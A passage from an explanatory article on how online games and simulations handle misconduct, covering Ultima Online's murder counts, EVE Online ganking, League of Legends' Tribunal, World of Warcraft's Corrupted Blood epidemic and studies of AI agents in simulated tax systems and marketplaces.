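In Ultima Online, a player who killed another could take the victim's belongings. *Online Justice Systems* (Sanderson, 2000) describes players standing naked outside the game's banks, begging for money to equip themselves again. Players were tempting targets because they tended to carry far more wealth than equally dangerous monsters.

According to Koster's *So Let's Get Practical* (1998), the designers made the towns safe and at first provided no other protection. They expected players to police the rest of the world. Text-based games had relied on skilled administrators to settle disputes, and Koster thought a large commercial game could not afford enough of them.

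Some players volunteered to police others. Virtually Blind's *Justice in Ultima Online* mentions a notorious killer who received an ultimatum to change or be hunted down. But Koster told Sanderson that the volunteers were too few and their punishments too mild. A killer could abandon a known character and return as somebody else. Policing also took up a volunteer's evening, while everyone nearby benefited. In *A UO postmortem of sorts* (2000), Koster wrote that the experience had convinced him that people are mostly selfish, and that one of his biggest disappointments was never finding "a way to have the good guys win". The size of the world probably made this worse. About nine months before launch, the team had to expand a design for 300 players to 3,000.

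### Notoriety and murder counts

Because players could not keep track of who had done what, the designers had the software do it. Their notoriety system scored different kinds of behaviour on a single scale. Koster later called this its key flaw, because the score was a poor way to identify criminals. Players also found harmful acts that the system ignored. On the website Lords of Death, a former killer recalls joining a gang while still holding the title "Noble Lord". He paralysed victims with a spell that did not affect his notoriety, and the others beat them to death. According to Crooked Timber's *More Broadwords, Less Crime?*, killers manipulated the reputation systems until their signals were nearly useless.

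In 1998 the designers replaced notoriety with a narrower system. Every character started as an "innocent", with a blue name. Attacking, robbing or looting an innocent turned the offender's name gray for a short time, and anyone could then attack the offender. A murdered innocent could report the killer and offer a bounty. Five reported murders in a short period turned the killer's name red. A red character could not use shops or the bank, and other players could kill it on sight.

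Sanderson found that each part of this system had a weakness.

| Rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Five reported murders in a short period turn a killer red | Killers could space out their murders |
| Harming an innocent turns the offender gray | Killers walked into somebody's area spell, then attacked the caster, who was now a "criminal" |
| A victim can strike back without penalty for two minutes | Victims who fled to heal often returned too late |
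| Penalties apply to a character | Thieves used throwaway characters and passed the loot to their main ones |

In practice, the rule against murder limited how often a player could commit it. One murder expired from a character's record after every eight hours the character spent online, so a killer could murder one person every eight hours indefinitely without turning red, or two if only half of all victims filed a report.

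The area-spell trick left the caster worse off than having no rule, because the software removed the caster's protection. It correctly recorded that the spell had hurt an innocent player, but not that the player had walked into it on purpose. Players could also lose protection through honest mistakes, because the software did not account for intent. Sanderson accidentally hit a companion during a fight, turned gray, and lost his belongings to a stranger who killed him for it.

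Over three weeks of play, strangers attacked Sanderson about once a day and killed him three times. About six in seven attacks therefore did not kill him, which suggests, from one player's experience, that the murder count missed most of the aggression. The operator's current rules, in Ultima Online Wiki's *The Murder System*, close one possible gap in the count. If the victim dies while the attacker is still flagged as a criminal, the attacker is guilty of murder even if something else struck the final blow.

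By March 2000, the operator had added longer-lasting penalties, according to a note circulated with Sanderson's article. The software now kept two murder counts. The short-term count, which still dropped by one every eight hours, determined whether a killer lost skills or strength on dying. The long-term count fell much more slowly and determined whether the killer was red. A third count, which never fell, rose each time a character changed from blue to red, and a character that changed too often stayed red permanently.

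Altered Gamer's *History Of Multiplayer PC Games* reports that killers adapted again, either by leaving characters logged in unattended until their murder counts expired or by travelling in groups too large for anyone to defeat. A character left online around the clock would lose three short-term murder counts a day.

### A safe copy of the world

In 2000 the operator stopped trying to deter killers throughout the game and split it into two copies of the same map. Players could still attack each other freely in Felucca, but in Trammel they could fight only by mutual consent. Most players moved to Trammel, according to a 2006 interview with Koster in The Escapist.

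Altered Gamer, citing the developer Dan Rubenfield, reports that subscriptions rose from 110,000 to 220,000 after the split, but these figures are second-hand and undated. The starting figure may also be too low, since the game already had more than 125,000 subscribers in 1999. If it had 125,000 just before the split, the increase was 76 percent rather than 100 percent.

Some of that growth may have had nothing to do with safety, since the update also doubled the amount of land and online games were attracting new customers anyway. Even so, the increase makes it very unlikely that the split drove away more people than it attracted, although it upset some committed killers. The game peaked at 250,000 subscribers in July 2003.

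The migration to Trammel is an imperfect measure of how much people disliked being killed. Koster observed in 2000 that safe areas tend to be much more profitable for everyone, including players who would otherwise enjoy the danger. Once the potential victims had left, killers also had less reason to stay in Felucca.

Koster opposed the split and still thought in 2006 that the penalties had been gradually reducing attacks. He would have preferred to let player-run cities control fighting on their own land. But *The neverending griefing discussion*, his 2024 post, quotes his own later judgement that the game lost "many hundreds of thousands of players" because of two years of slowly tightening rules. Both claims could be true, because players may have quit faster than attacks declined. The operator published no count of killings over time, so outsiders can't check whether the penalties were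 working.

Banning attacks does not stop players from harming each other. Koster had seen players in text-based games get around similar bans by healing the monster that somebody else was fighting. His list of possible attacks in a world without combat between players includes killing a victim's pet or the monster the victim was hunting. But he conceded that EverQuest had proved him wrong about the cost of policing such a system, at least for a game of its size. In *A Philosophical Statement on Playerkilling*, he described taking away a murderer's ability to kill, a penalty he thought of only after leaving the company. Players might then have been able to police the game themselves, because a convicted killer could not have fought off the volunteers.

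### EVE's police set a price

In high-security space, EVE Online's automated police easily catch attackers, but they take 6 to 19 seconds to do so, depending on how secure the region is. Because this delay is predictable, attackers can work out in advance how many ships they need and how much they will lose. Players call this a suicide attack because the attackers expect to lose their ships.

Suppose a hauler can absorb 30,000 points of damage and each attacking ship deals 500 points a second. With 19 seconds, each attacker can deal 9,500 points, so four are enough. With 6 seconds, each can deal only 3,000, and the job takes ten. An accomplice whom the police have no reason to attack then collects whatever cargo survives. The expected profit is

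$$rV - n(L-I),$$

where $V$ is the value of the cargo, $r$ the share the attackers expect to recover, $n$ the number of attacking ships, $L$ the cost of each ship and $I$ its insurance payout.

For years the game's automated insurance paid out even when the police had destroyed the ship. CCP ended these payouts in the Crucible expansion of November 2011. If each attacking ship costs 10 million ISK, insurance used to return 6 million of it, and half the cargo survives, the change raises the minimum cargo value worth attacking from 8 million to 20 million ISK per attacking ship.

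| Police delay | Ships needed | Minimum cargo with insurance | Minimum cargo without insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 seconds | 4 | 32 million ISK | 80 million ISK |
| 6 seconds | 10 | 80 million ISK | 200 million ISK |

A hauler carrying 50 million ISK in the less secure region was profitable to attack before the change but not afterwards. If the attackers find a 4 million ISK ship that does the same damage, however, the thresholds for a profitable attack return to their previous levels.

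Players moved towards cheap ships, especially destroyers. The Crucible update made this easier by increasing destroyers' rate of fire and introducing battlecruisers that carried battleship-sized guns. Its insurance rule made each lost ship more expensive to the attacker, but its ship changes let attackers do the same damage with cheaper ships. Comparing the number of attacks before and after the update would therefore not isolate the effect of the insurance rule.

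A penalty based on cost also does little to stop attackers who don't need the cargo. In 2012 the alliance Goonswarm paid players to destroy mining ships, many of them in high-security space. A miner's ore might be worth almost nothing to the attackers, but Goonswarm's payment could cover their losses.

### League of Legends replaces its juries

Deciding whether a chat message is abusive takes judgement, unlike establishing whether one ship fired on another. In 2011 Riot Games gave that decision to League of Legends players. Its Tribunal showed volunteers the chat logs of reported players, and the volunteers voted to punish or pardon each one.

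The votes also provided training data for software. Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB!*, used more than 10 million reports about 1.46 million players to train a program to predict the juries' verdicts. It performed well on cases where the jurors had been nearly unanimous. Such software could save jurors a lot of time on obvious cases, but it is least useful in disputed cases, where a second opinion matters most. Like the bot detector trained on NCSOFT's bans, the program could only learn to match past decisions, including any unfair ones.

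Punished players often complained that they did not know what they had done. Scientific American reported that when Riot told offenders only the type of behaviour involved, 50 percent avoided another punishable offence over the next three months. When Riot also sent them the chat logs and the Tribunal's judgement, 65 percent did. But these explanations could take up to two weeks to arrive. Riot closed the Tribunal in 2014 and later introduced software that judged cases and sent the evidence within minutes. The share who avoided further punishment rose to 92 percent, and verbal abuse in ranked matches fell by 40 percent.

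The increase from 50 to 65 percent fits the idea that people change more easily when they know what they did wrong. It is weaker evidence than Riot's randomised messages, because the published account doesn't say that players were randomly chosen to get an explanation. The 92 percent figure is even harder to interpret, because the new software changed the speed of punishment, the judge and possibly the threshold for punishment all at once. If it punished milder offenders, more of the punished players would have behaved well afterwards anyway.

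Many offenders would avoid a second penalty even if the first had no effect. Lin had found that most abuse came from ordinary people having a bad day. A player who gets one penalty a year on average, at random times, has about a 78 percent chance of going a given three-month period without one. To find out how much the penalties helped, Riot would have needed to compare punished players with similar offenders it had not punished.

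### When the world is about to end

Murder counts, lost ships and chat penalties all deter misconduct through its later consequences. Many people would also behave well without them, because they expect to meet the same players again. In game theory, this kind of cooperation can break down when everyone knows the final date. Players have no selfish reason to cooperate on the last day, so cheating the day before loses them no future cooperation. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day.

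A test version of the Korean fantasy game ArcheAge came close to these conditions. Its operator ran the test for about 11 weeks, from December 2011 to February 2012, and then deleted every character and possession. *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) analysed 275 million records of actions by the test's 81,174 players.

The game treated killing a character of one's own race as murder and imposed penalties for it. The ratio of murders to permitted kills started high, fell, and then rose again in the last third of the test. But only 334 players committed a murder in the last two weeks. That is 0.4 percent of the 81,174 who took part, though many had stopped playing by then. Kang and colleagues don't report how many were still active, but their other figures imply that at least 3,150 people played to the end, so at most about 11 percent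 of active players murdered somebody in those two weeks.

Some of the 334 had been killing other players throughout the test. Kang and colleagues sorted them into four groups by their activity during the test, and in one group murders rose sharply near the end. The approaching deletion probably removed some players' inhibitions, but the great majority of players still murdered nobody.

Most players did give up self-improvement. On the last day they gained fewer levels and completed fewer quests, whose rewards would have been useful only later. They sent more mail and formed more groups. They also made more items, perhaps because a failed attempt no longer mattered. Kang and colleagues expected people to spend their remaining money, but spending as a share of wealth stayed fairly stable from the fourth week and may have fallen slightly towards the end. Public chat did not turn gloomy.

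### People who quit and people who stayed

To separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of leaving, Kang and colleagues compared people who stayed to the end with people who had quit earlier. They looked at players who had logged in on at least five days and counted an action as unusually frequent if

$$a_{\text{last}} > \bar a + 2\sigma,$$

where $a_{\text{last}}$ is how often the player did it on the last day, and $\bar a$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation for that player's earlier days. An action was unusually rare if it fell more than two standard deviations below the mean.

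By this measure, 41 percent of players did something unusual on their last day. But the researchers tracked 75 kinds of action, and a player who regularly does just 12 unrelated things has about a 43 percent chance of crossing at least one of these limits on an ordinary day, if the daily counts follow a normal distribution. Without the same calculation for ordinary days, the 41 percent is poor evidence that last days differ from other days.

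Kang and colleagues ranked actions by how strongly they tended to increase on the last day. Killing others ranked sixth among players who quit early but only 48th among those who stayed. Neither group would face later penalties, so the lack of consequences can't explain the difference by itself. Kang and colleagues suggest that players who quit had lost their attachment to the game, while those who stayed felt some loyalty to it.

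The killing might also have come before the decision to quit. The researchers identified each player's last day afterwards from the records, and many who quit may not have known that they wouldn't be back. A player who quit after an evening of bitter fights would look the same as one who had already decided to quit and went on a killing spree before leaving.

Players who stayed could still face consequences for their behavior, because this was the fourth of five closed tests before the game's official launch. The operator deleted characters, but players could remember who had betrayed them and meet the same people in the next version. Testers may also differ from ordinary customers, and many probably knew from earlier tests what a deletion was like. The study is therefore good evidence that a game population doesn't necessarily turn violent when its characters are about to be deleted, but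 weaker evidence about how people behave when they will never meet again.

### Returning good and bad treatment in Pardus

Pardus, a browser game about trading and fighting in space, has no planned end, so its players can return favors or attacks over months or years. *Multirelational Organization of Large-scale Social Networks in an Online World* (Szell, Lambiotte and Thurner, 2010) maps six kinds of relationship among them: friendship, private messages, trade, enmity, attacks and bounties. Players usually returned friendly ties but returned hostile ones much less often, so a player could be named as an enemy by many others without naming them back.

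Thurner, Szell and Sinatra (2012) studied the order of players' actions in *Emergence of Good Conduct, Scaling and Zipf Laws in Human Behavioral Sequences in an Online World*. Players became much more likely to do something hostile immediately after suffering a hostile act, and friendly treatment made friendly acts more likely. Hostile acts also came in runs.

Some of this is very likely reciprocity, but wars could produce much the same pattern. If two alliances are fighting, their members will attack and be attacked on the same days whether or not anyone is taking personal revenge. The classification is also rough, because the researchers counted every private message as friendly, even though some are threats.

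## The Corrupted Blood epidemic

Unlike players in Pardus, who had to choose to attack somebody, World of Warcraft players killed each other in September 2005 by standing too close. They were spreading an infection called Corrupted Blood, which the game's operator, Blizzard Entertainment, had created for a single battle but which escaped into the game's largest cities. The epidemic, which Blizzard had not programmed, arose from several rules that were each harmless alone.

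### A chain of harmless rules

On 13 September a patch opened Zul'Gurub, a jungle city where groups of up to 20 strong players fought a winged serpent called Hakkar. During the fight Hakkar infected a player, and the infection spread to anyone standing nearby. According to Meyer's *20 years ago*, the infection took 200 health points every two seconds for ten seconds, or about 1,000 in total. Characters at the highest level could survive that. It was enough to kill weaker characters, but Blizzard never expected them to meet Hakkar.

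In *The untapped potential of virtual game worlds*, Lofgren and Fefferman (2007), two epidemiologists who knew the game, reconstructed how the infection escaped and persisted.

| Rule | Ordinary purpose | Effect in the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| The infection passes to anyone nearby | Makes players keep their distance in one battle | Spread quickly through crowded markets |
| Players can travel instantly | Saves a long journey back to a city | Brought the infection from a remote jungle to the capitals |
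| Dismissed pets keep their condition | Lets owners protect pets during a fight | Stored the infection until the owner recalled the pet |
| Computer-run characters are very hard to kill | Stops players from murdering shopkeepers | Shopkeepers and guards passed on the infection without dying |
| Dead characters come back to life | Lets people keep playing | Gave the infection new victims |

Pets were crucial in spreading the infection to cities. Some players fight alongside an animal, and they often dismissed it when it was in danger because the game penalised them heavily if it died. In PC Gamer's *How Blizzard coped with World of Warcraft's blood plague*, the engineer Collin Murray explained that the designers had forgotten to clear the infection from pets. The game saved a dismissed pet with its infection, and when the owner recalled it in a city, it infected everyone nearby.

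Lofgren and Fefferman thought that players also carried the infection out of Zul'Gurub by teleporting. This is doubtful, because Meyer reports that the software cured players as they left, and Blizzard's engineers mention only pets as carriers. The disagreement doesn't change the overall account much, because Lofgren and Fefferman still considered pets the main carriers.

Blizzard had apparently seen players use pets to spread a curse before. In *World of Warcraft is Infectious* (2005), a Slashdot discussion started by a user called ringbarer, players described an earlier monster whose curse made its victim explode. Someone had dismissed a cursed pet and summoned it again in a crowded trading hall. One commenter wrote that Blizzard then made pets immune to that curse. If this is right, Blizzard had fixed one spell but left in place the rule that let pets keep the effects of others while dismissed.

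### Why the infection outlasted the crowds

The outbreak might soon have ended if only players could have caught the infection, according to Lofgren and Fefferman. Weak characters died within seconds and many survivors left, so infected players would soon have had too few people nearby to keep it spreading. But the game's shopkeepers and guards stayed, and Meyer reports that the infection never expired on them.

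A small model shows why this matters. Suppose $N$ players are in a city, and each round lasts as long as one infection. Every infected player infects $aN$ others per round, and the infected shopkeepers infect a share $b$ of everyone present. Victims recover or come back to life by the next round and can catch the infection again. While most players are healthy, the number infected in the next round is roughly

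$$I_{t+1}=aNI_t+bN.$$

If $a$ is 0.01 and the city has 200 players, each infected player infects two others and the outbreak grows. If 180 players leave, each infected player infects 0.2 others. Suppose 5 of the 20 who stay are infected, and that the shopkeepers, if they carry the infection, infect a tenth of the players each round.

| Round | Infected players, no carriers ($b=0$) | Infected players, with carriers ($b=0.1$) |
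|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.52 |

With carriers, the number of infected players levels off at $bN/(1-aN)$, which is 2.5, instead of falling to zero as it does without them. If the last 20 players also leave, only the shopkeepers are still infected. When 200 people return, the shopkeepers infect about 20 of them in the first round, and each of those can infect two more.

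According to PC Gamer, the plague subsided when a city emptied and flared up when players came back. The shopkeepers could have caused these flare-ups, but so could one player calling back an infected pet, and nobody recorded how many infections came from each.

### What players did

Shane Dabiri, Blizzard's chief of staff, told PC Gamer that some players stayed in the wilderness and warned others not to return to town. Lofgren and Fefferman report that some stopped playing until Blizzard fixed the problem.

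Players with healing powers went to help. In GamesRadar+'s *There was just a panic*, the player Eoin Winters recalled people standing at the bridge into the city of Stormwind and removing the infection from others. This worked for about a day, until players from the opposing faction began killing the healers, and by the third day Stormwind was empty.

Other players came to see the outbreak. Boman and Johansson (2007), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread in Synthetic Populations*, describe people gathering in the city of Ironforge because that was where the most was happening. One Slashdot commenter heard about it and walked a level 6 character there, and the first burst of damage killed the character. Lofgren and Fefferman exposed their own characters out of curiosity, a motive they had never included in an epidemic model.

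Some players spread the infection on purpose. One told GamesRadar+ of feeling "a smug sense of satisfaction" at seeing the city of Orgrimmar deserted. According to Science Friday's *Revisiting Lessons Learned From World Of Warcraft's Virtual Pandemic*, players also blamed pet owners for the outbreak and suspected that Blizzard had engineered it. A few Slashdot commenters had assumed it was a planned event. That belief could easily have made players less careful, since those expecting entertainment had a reason to approach the outbreak.

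These accounts are good evidence that each kind of behaviour occurred, but not of how common it was, because players who simply logged off had little to post about. The amount of damage isn't good evidence of the number of culprits either, because one player with an infected pet could empty a whole market.

### Why the quarantine failed

Blizzard's staff tried to quarantine infected players, but the players kept escaping. Nautilus' *How World of Warcraft Might Help Head Off the Next Pandemic* (2014) adds that some didn't know where to go, and that a group of players formed a militia that tried and failed to enforce the quarantine. Lofgren and Fefferman blamed the speed of the infection, the difficulty of sealing off part of the game and, probably, players' resistance. They argued that numerical methods alone could not have predicted the failure accurately, because it depended on human choices.

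This probably puts too much weight on disobedience. Even if every infected player had cooperated, shopkeepers in the cities and pets in storage would still have carried the infection. The infection also lasted only ten seconds, so it would have ended, or killed its victim, before staff could move most players. A model that included these facts would have predicted failure even with an obedient population.

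On 17 September Blizzard restarted its servers one after another with a correction meant to confine the infection to Zul'Gurub, but soon admitted that it hadn't worked. Infected pets are a likely reason, because their saved records could survive a restart. The lead engineer, John Cash, told PC Gamer that the team could either check every pet on every server in the world or add clumsy code to check each pet when its owner summoned it. After nearly a month, Blizzard fixed the problem completely by making pets immune to the infection.

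Lofgren and Fefferman write that the outbreak stopped when Blizzard reset the affected servers and removed the effect, an option that public-health officials don't have. But accounts of the reset differ. Nautilus reports that Blizzard restored the world to its state before the outbreak. The epidemiologist Balicer (2007) writes in *Modeling Infectious Diseases Dissemination Through Online Role-Playing Games* that administrators gave players a "spell" that cured them. Meyer notes that many sources mention a "hard reset" without explaining it in detail.

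The outbreak's length and starting date are uncertain too. Tufts Journal's *Virtual Plague* calls it a five-day epidemic, while in PC Gamer's account it lasted almost a month. Both could be right if most servers were soon free of the infection but the pet bug remained. The patch came out on Tuesday 13 September, but a Slashdot commenter wrote the following Tuesday that the plague had "hit last Friday". It may have reached different servers on different days.

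### How healers may have prolonged the outbreak

Healing a patient could also spread the infection. Suppose an infected character infects one person every two seconds. A weak character who dies after two seconds infects one person. If a healer keeps restoring that character's health, it survives the full ten seconds of the infection and infects five. The healer will probably catch the infection too and may carry it to the next patient. Resurrecting the dead adds to the problem, because they return uninfected to a street full of infected people.

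Lofgren and Fefferman presented this as a possibility and acknowledged that healers may also have saved many of the characters they treated. The overall effect depended on which powers the healers used. Restoring an infected player's health kept them contagious for longer, while removing the infection, as the volunteers did at the Stormwind bridge, shortened that time. A cured player gained no immunity but could turn back before entering the city. Dead characters could also revive without help, so a healer who resurrected them may only have returned them to the crowd sooner. Nobody counted how often healers did each of these things, so we can't tell whether they prolonged the outbreak overall.

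### What the researchers could measure

When the outbreak began, Fefferman called Blizzard to ask for data. According to Nautilus, the company had kept no records of where players were, how they moved or what spells they cast. Lofgren and Fefferman relied instead on forum posts, videos and accounts from players, and they acknowledged that nobody had recorded the outbreak to research standards.

Balicer's paper, published six months before theirs, also drew on players' forums and blogs. Balicer compares the pets to ducks that carry avian influenza without symptoms, and teleporting to the air travel that spread SARS in 2003. Balicer also suggests that malicious players may have kept each other alive with constant healing until they reached a city. The two papers describe most of the mechanism in the same way, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because they used similar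 player accounts and cited the same BBC News report.

Lofgren and Fefferman also estimated how contagious the infection was, using the standard epidemiological measure $R_0$, the average number of people one case infects directly when everyone else is susceptible. From the few parameters they knew, they put $R_0$ at about 100 per hour in the capital cities and transport hubs, and noted that the real value was not public.

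In *A pox on virtual plagues*, Hanage (2007) objected that they had confused $R_0$ with a rate. $R_0$ counts infections per case, not per hour, and the distinction matters a lot here. At 100 infections an hour, a player who is contagious for ten seconds infects

$$100\times\frac{10}{3{,}600}\approx0.28$$

others on average, so an outbreak among players alone would die out. At the same rate, a shopkeeper who stays contagious for a day causes 2,400 infections. The real rate in a packed market was probably much higher than 100 an hour. Lofgren told Nautilus that anyone close to an infected character was certain to catch it, and a player who infects ten bystanders in ten seconds is spreading it at a rate of 3,600 an hour.

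### Four million players, not four million victims

Nobody knows how many players caught Corrupted Blood. A BBC News report from that month, which lfcrule1972 (2005) copied into the forum thread *World of Warcraft virtual plague*, described thousands of victims on only a few servers. Boman and Johansson mention tens of thousands of deaths on at least three servers. These figures are compatible because one player could die many times.

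Lofgren and Fefferman's figure of 4 million is an estimate of the game's whole population, based on an analysis of subscriptions. It is easy to mistake for the number of players affected, because the paper opens with 4 million players encountering an epidemic and later describes a plague that affected millions.

Press accounts turned this into a count of victims. The A.V. Club's *Revisit the 2005 virus that infected World Of Warcraft* states that over 4 million players were infected, and Meyer gives an estimate of 4 million affected. GamesRadar+ claims that Blizzard knew exactly how many people were infected at any one time, which contradicts what Fefferman told Nautilus. Tufts Journal describes the uncontrolled plague as intentional, although Blizzard intended only the infection inside the battle.

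### Critics and replies

Lofgren and Fefferman mainly argued for using games in future disease research. Fefferman explained in Utne Reader's *A User-Friendly Computer Virus* that disease models work well once researchers know how people will behave, but that researchers are bad at choosing what behaviour to assume. In a game, they could set a disease's properties, watch real people react to it, and repeat the test on other servers.

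Hanage accepted that ordinary models rely on how people behaved before an outbreak, but saw no reason to trust World of Warcraft more than observations of real epidemics such as SARS. In the game, nobody gained immunity, dead characters came back to life and people mixed in unusual ways. Balicer had already warned that players' willingness to take risks depends heavily on the penalty for dying. Boman and Johansson thought any such game was probably too complex to have implications for real disease.

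Oultram's *Virtual plagues and real-world pandemics* (2013) critically examined the claims that this incident, and online games in general, can inform epidemic research. The claim about the incident is harder to defend because the records are poor. A planned outbreak with full logs would solve that problem, but players would still know that their characters could come back to life.

Two researchers disagreed in Nautilus about how seriously players take that threat. Castronova compared losing a character to losing a pet, which is painful but nothing like one's own death. Jeremy Bailenson, who runs a virtual-reality laboratory at Stanford, thought the danger triggered a basic survival instinct, as when people flinch from a virtual ball. Bailenson's explanation may fit players who ran from an infected crowd, but it doesn't fit those who travelled to Ironforge to see the bodies.

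Lofgren replied in the same article that nobody should copy results from the game into the real world. He considered the outbreak useful for finding behaviour that models had left out. His later models of hospital infections include staff who forget to wash their hands.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Lofgren and Fefferman had another chance to respond to critics who had said that real people don't set out to infect others. In PC Gamer's *The researchers who once studied WoW's Corrupted Blood plague*, Lofgren said that wilfully ignoring the risk comes "pretty close", and gave the example of someone who goes to a concert and then visits an elderly grandmother. Fefferman said that players' discussions of the plague had led her to study how people form their ideas of risk together.

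Lofgren's reply is a fair defence of including careless people in a model, but a less convincing comparison of motives, which matter when choosing a response. Lofgren told GamesRadar+ that some people go to work ill because they have no sick leave. Paid leave could keep many of them at home, but no similar measure would stop a player who enjoys watching others die.

### Planned plagues and new accidents

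Other operators have created epidemics on purpose. Boman and Johansson describe the Gray Plague in Kingdom of Loathing, which spread through chat and private messages regardless of where players were on the map. Three days after the first infections, players noticed that the text of infected players' messages had turned from black to grey. One remedy hid the symptoms but left the player contagious. Another cured the player only until the next contact with an infected person. The operator then introduced a serum that gave lasting immunity, and players mostly wiped out the plague in three days. Corrupted Blood had no such serum, so a cured player could catch it again seconds later.

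Blizzard released a planned plague in World of Warcraft on 22 October 2008. Characters who inspected mysterious crates became infected and had ten minutes to find a cure before they turned into zombies. Healing spells and some computer-run characters could cure the infection. As the plague grew, Blizzard shortened the time limit and made cures less reliable. Many players didn't want to take part, and Blizzard ended the event after six days because players complained that it was disrupting the rest of the game.

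Later planned plagues changed players' incentives. In 2012 the operator of Star Wars: The Old Republic gave special items to characters who succumbed to a disease. This gave players a reason to catch it, although some moved their trading to remote places to avoid it. Blizzard's 2020 zombie invasion made participation more voluntary, but some new characters could still die without choosing to take part. These events don't replicate the 2005 outbreak well, because the operators changed the danger, cures and rewards all at once.

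During COVID-19, fans running an early version of World of Warcraft staged an outbreak that was closer to an experiment than the original. It infected 88 percent of active players, and the share fell to 42.2 percent after measures such as isolation. There was no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect players losing interest or learning to avoid infection.

Accidents have continued. Icy Veins' *The Legendary Corrupted Blood Plague/Pandemic Is Back in Season of Discovery* (2024) reports an outbreak in Stormwind whose cause was unclear, because Blizzard's old safeguards still seemed to be in place. Some players suspected a similar disease from another dungeon. Parker's *World Of Warcraft Plague Kills Players, Makes Infected Spread Nasty Green Goo* (2026) describes a new infection in July 2026 that killed players and filled inns with contagious goo. Qué!'s *La plaga de World of Warcraft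 vuelve* (2026) traces it to an error in a dungeon and reports that Blizzard fixed it within hours. This was far quicker than in 2005, though the bug may have been easier to fix.

In November 2026, Euronews' *World of Warcraft Forever revives Corrupted Blood virtual plague studied by epidemiologists* reported that the original disease had returned. In 2007, Lofgren and Fefferman had urged researchers to record how many infections come from each route in any future planned outbreak. With those figures, researchers could measure how much pets, shopkeepers and players each contribute to the spread, which nobody could do in 2005.

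## AI agents in game worlds and simulated economies

Researchers can rerun a simulated world of AI agents and change one rule each time. They can't do this with the 2005 outbreak, for example to see what would have happened if pets had been immune. They have tried this method with taxes and with a marketplace, but in a simulated town that became known for its crime, they changed the AI models and kept the rules the same.

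### A tax planner and its taxpayers

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), an early example from the software company Salesforce, predates agents built on chatbots. It put four or ten agents on a grid where they could gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses for income. Each agent was a neural network that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning), with a reward that rose with its coins and fell with its work. Agents that earned little per house learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

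Another neural network, the planner, set income tax rates at the start of each of ten simulated years, and the software shared the revenue equally among the agents. The planner's task was to solve

$$\max_{\tau}\; W\big(\tau, a^*(\tau)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the set of tax rates, $a^*(\tau)$ is what the agents do once they have adapted to those rates, and $W$ is a measure of welfare, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

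This takes two learning loops. In the inner loop, agents try different ways of working under the current taxes and repeat whatever leaves them better off. In the outer loop, the planner tries different taxes and keeps those that raise welfare after the agents have responded.

A hypothetical agent that earns 200 coins over two years shows how the loops interact. If tax rates fall as income rises, the agent pays 40 percent on the first 100 coins it earns each year and 10 percent on the rest. If they rise with income, it pays 10 percent on the first 100 and 40 percent on the rest.

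| Income in year 1 | Income in year 2 | Total tax, falling rates | Total tax, rising rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

When tax rates fall as income rises, the agent eventually learns in the inner loop that earning everything in one year saves 30 coins. A planner that had observed only steady earners would predict 80 coins in revenue and collect 50. In the outer loop, the planner might then raise the upper rate to 40 percent, so that agents owe 80 coins under either pattern. It would keep the change only if agents didn't cut back their work so much that welfare fell.

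Zheng and colleagues' high-income agents learned to shift income between years to pay less tax. As the example predicts, they did not do this under a simplified version of the US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

Training the agents and the planner together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other is trying to solve. An agent that meets heavy taxes before it has learned to earn may stop working. The team therefore introduced the penalty for labour gradually, then exposed the agents to random tax rates, and only later let the planner concentrate on raising welfare.

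### How well the learned tax did

The team compared the planner's taxes with no tax, the simplified US tax and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a simple economy where 100 agents each made one decision and the Saez formula is optimal, the planner set almost the same rates as the formula. In the main four-agent world, the product of equality and productivity was 12 percent higher under the planner's taxes than under the Saez tax, averaged over ten training runs. With ten agents, the gain was 8.6 percent. *The AI Economist* (2020), an earlier version of the work, reported a gain of 16 percent.

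The formula requires an estimate of how strongly income responds to taxes. Zheng and colleagues tried many values and used the one that worked best, an elasticity of about 3, so the comparison was fair to the formula. A standard regression on the simulation's tax records would have given 0.87.

Much of that gap arose because the agents affected one another. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rose, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. The two least skilled agents then earned less from selling them, although their incomes were below that bracket. Even with complete logs, an analyst who treated each agent's response as independent could therefore have chosen the wrong tax.

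Zheng and colleagues write that their method avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new policy, but the agents can adapt only in ways the simulation allows. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the ranking of the taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on agents having no way to respond beyond those simulated. The agents could not hide income or leave, for example, whereas unhappy players of Ultima Online could cancel their subscriptions.

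### A market where agents buy and sell

More recent studies use agents built on language models, which can negotiate in ordinary English. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft had such agents shop for invented customers and sell for invented restaurants and building contractors. The small market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger one had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The team ran each experiment five times.

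A customer might want certain dishes from a restaurant with parking. The buying agent searched for businesses, questioned their agents, received offers and paid for one. The team scored each purchase as

$$U = VF - P,$$

where $V$ is the value of a suitable purchase to the customer, $P$ is the price, and $F$ is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set $V$ at twice the average price. If a meal normally costs $20, buying a suitable one for $18 scores 22. A $15 meal from a restaurant without the required parking scores −15.

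The team then varied the search rule. When the software gave each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total score. When agents had to write their own queries and read pages of ten results, scores fell, although most of the leading models still did better than choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

In the larger restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced total customer welfare by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be able to do better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases.

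### Why more choice could hurt

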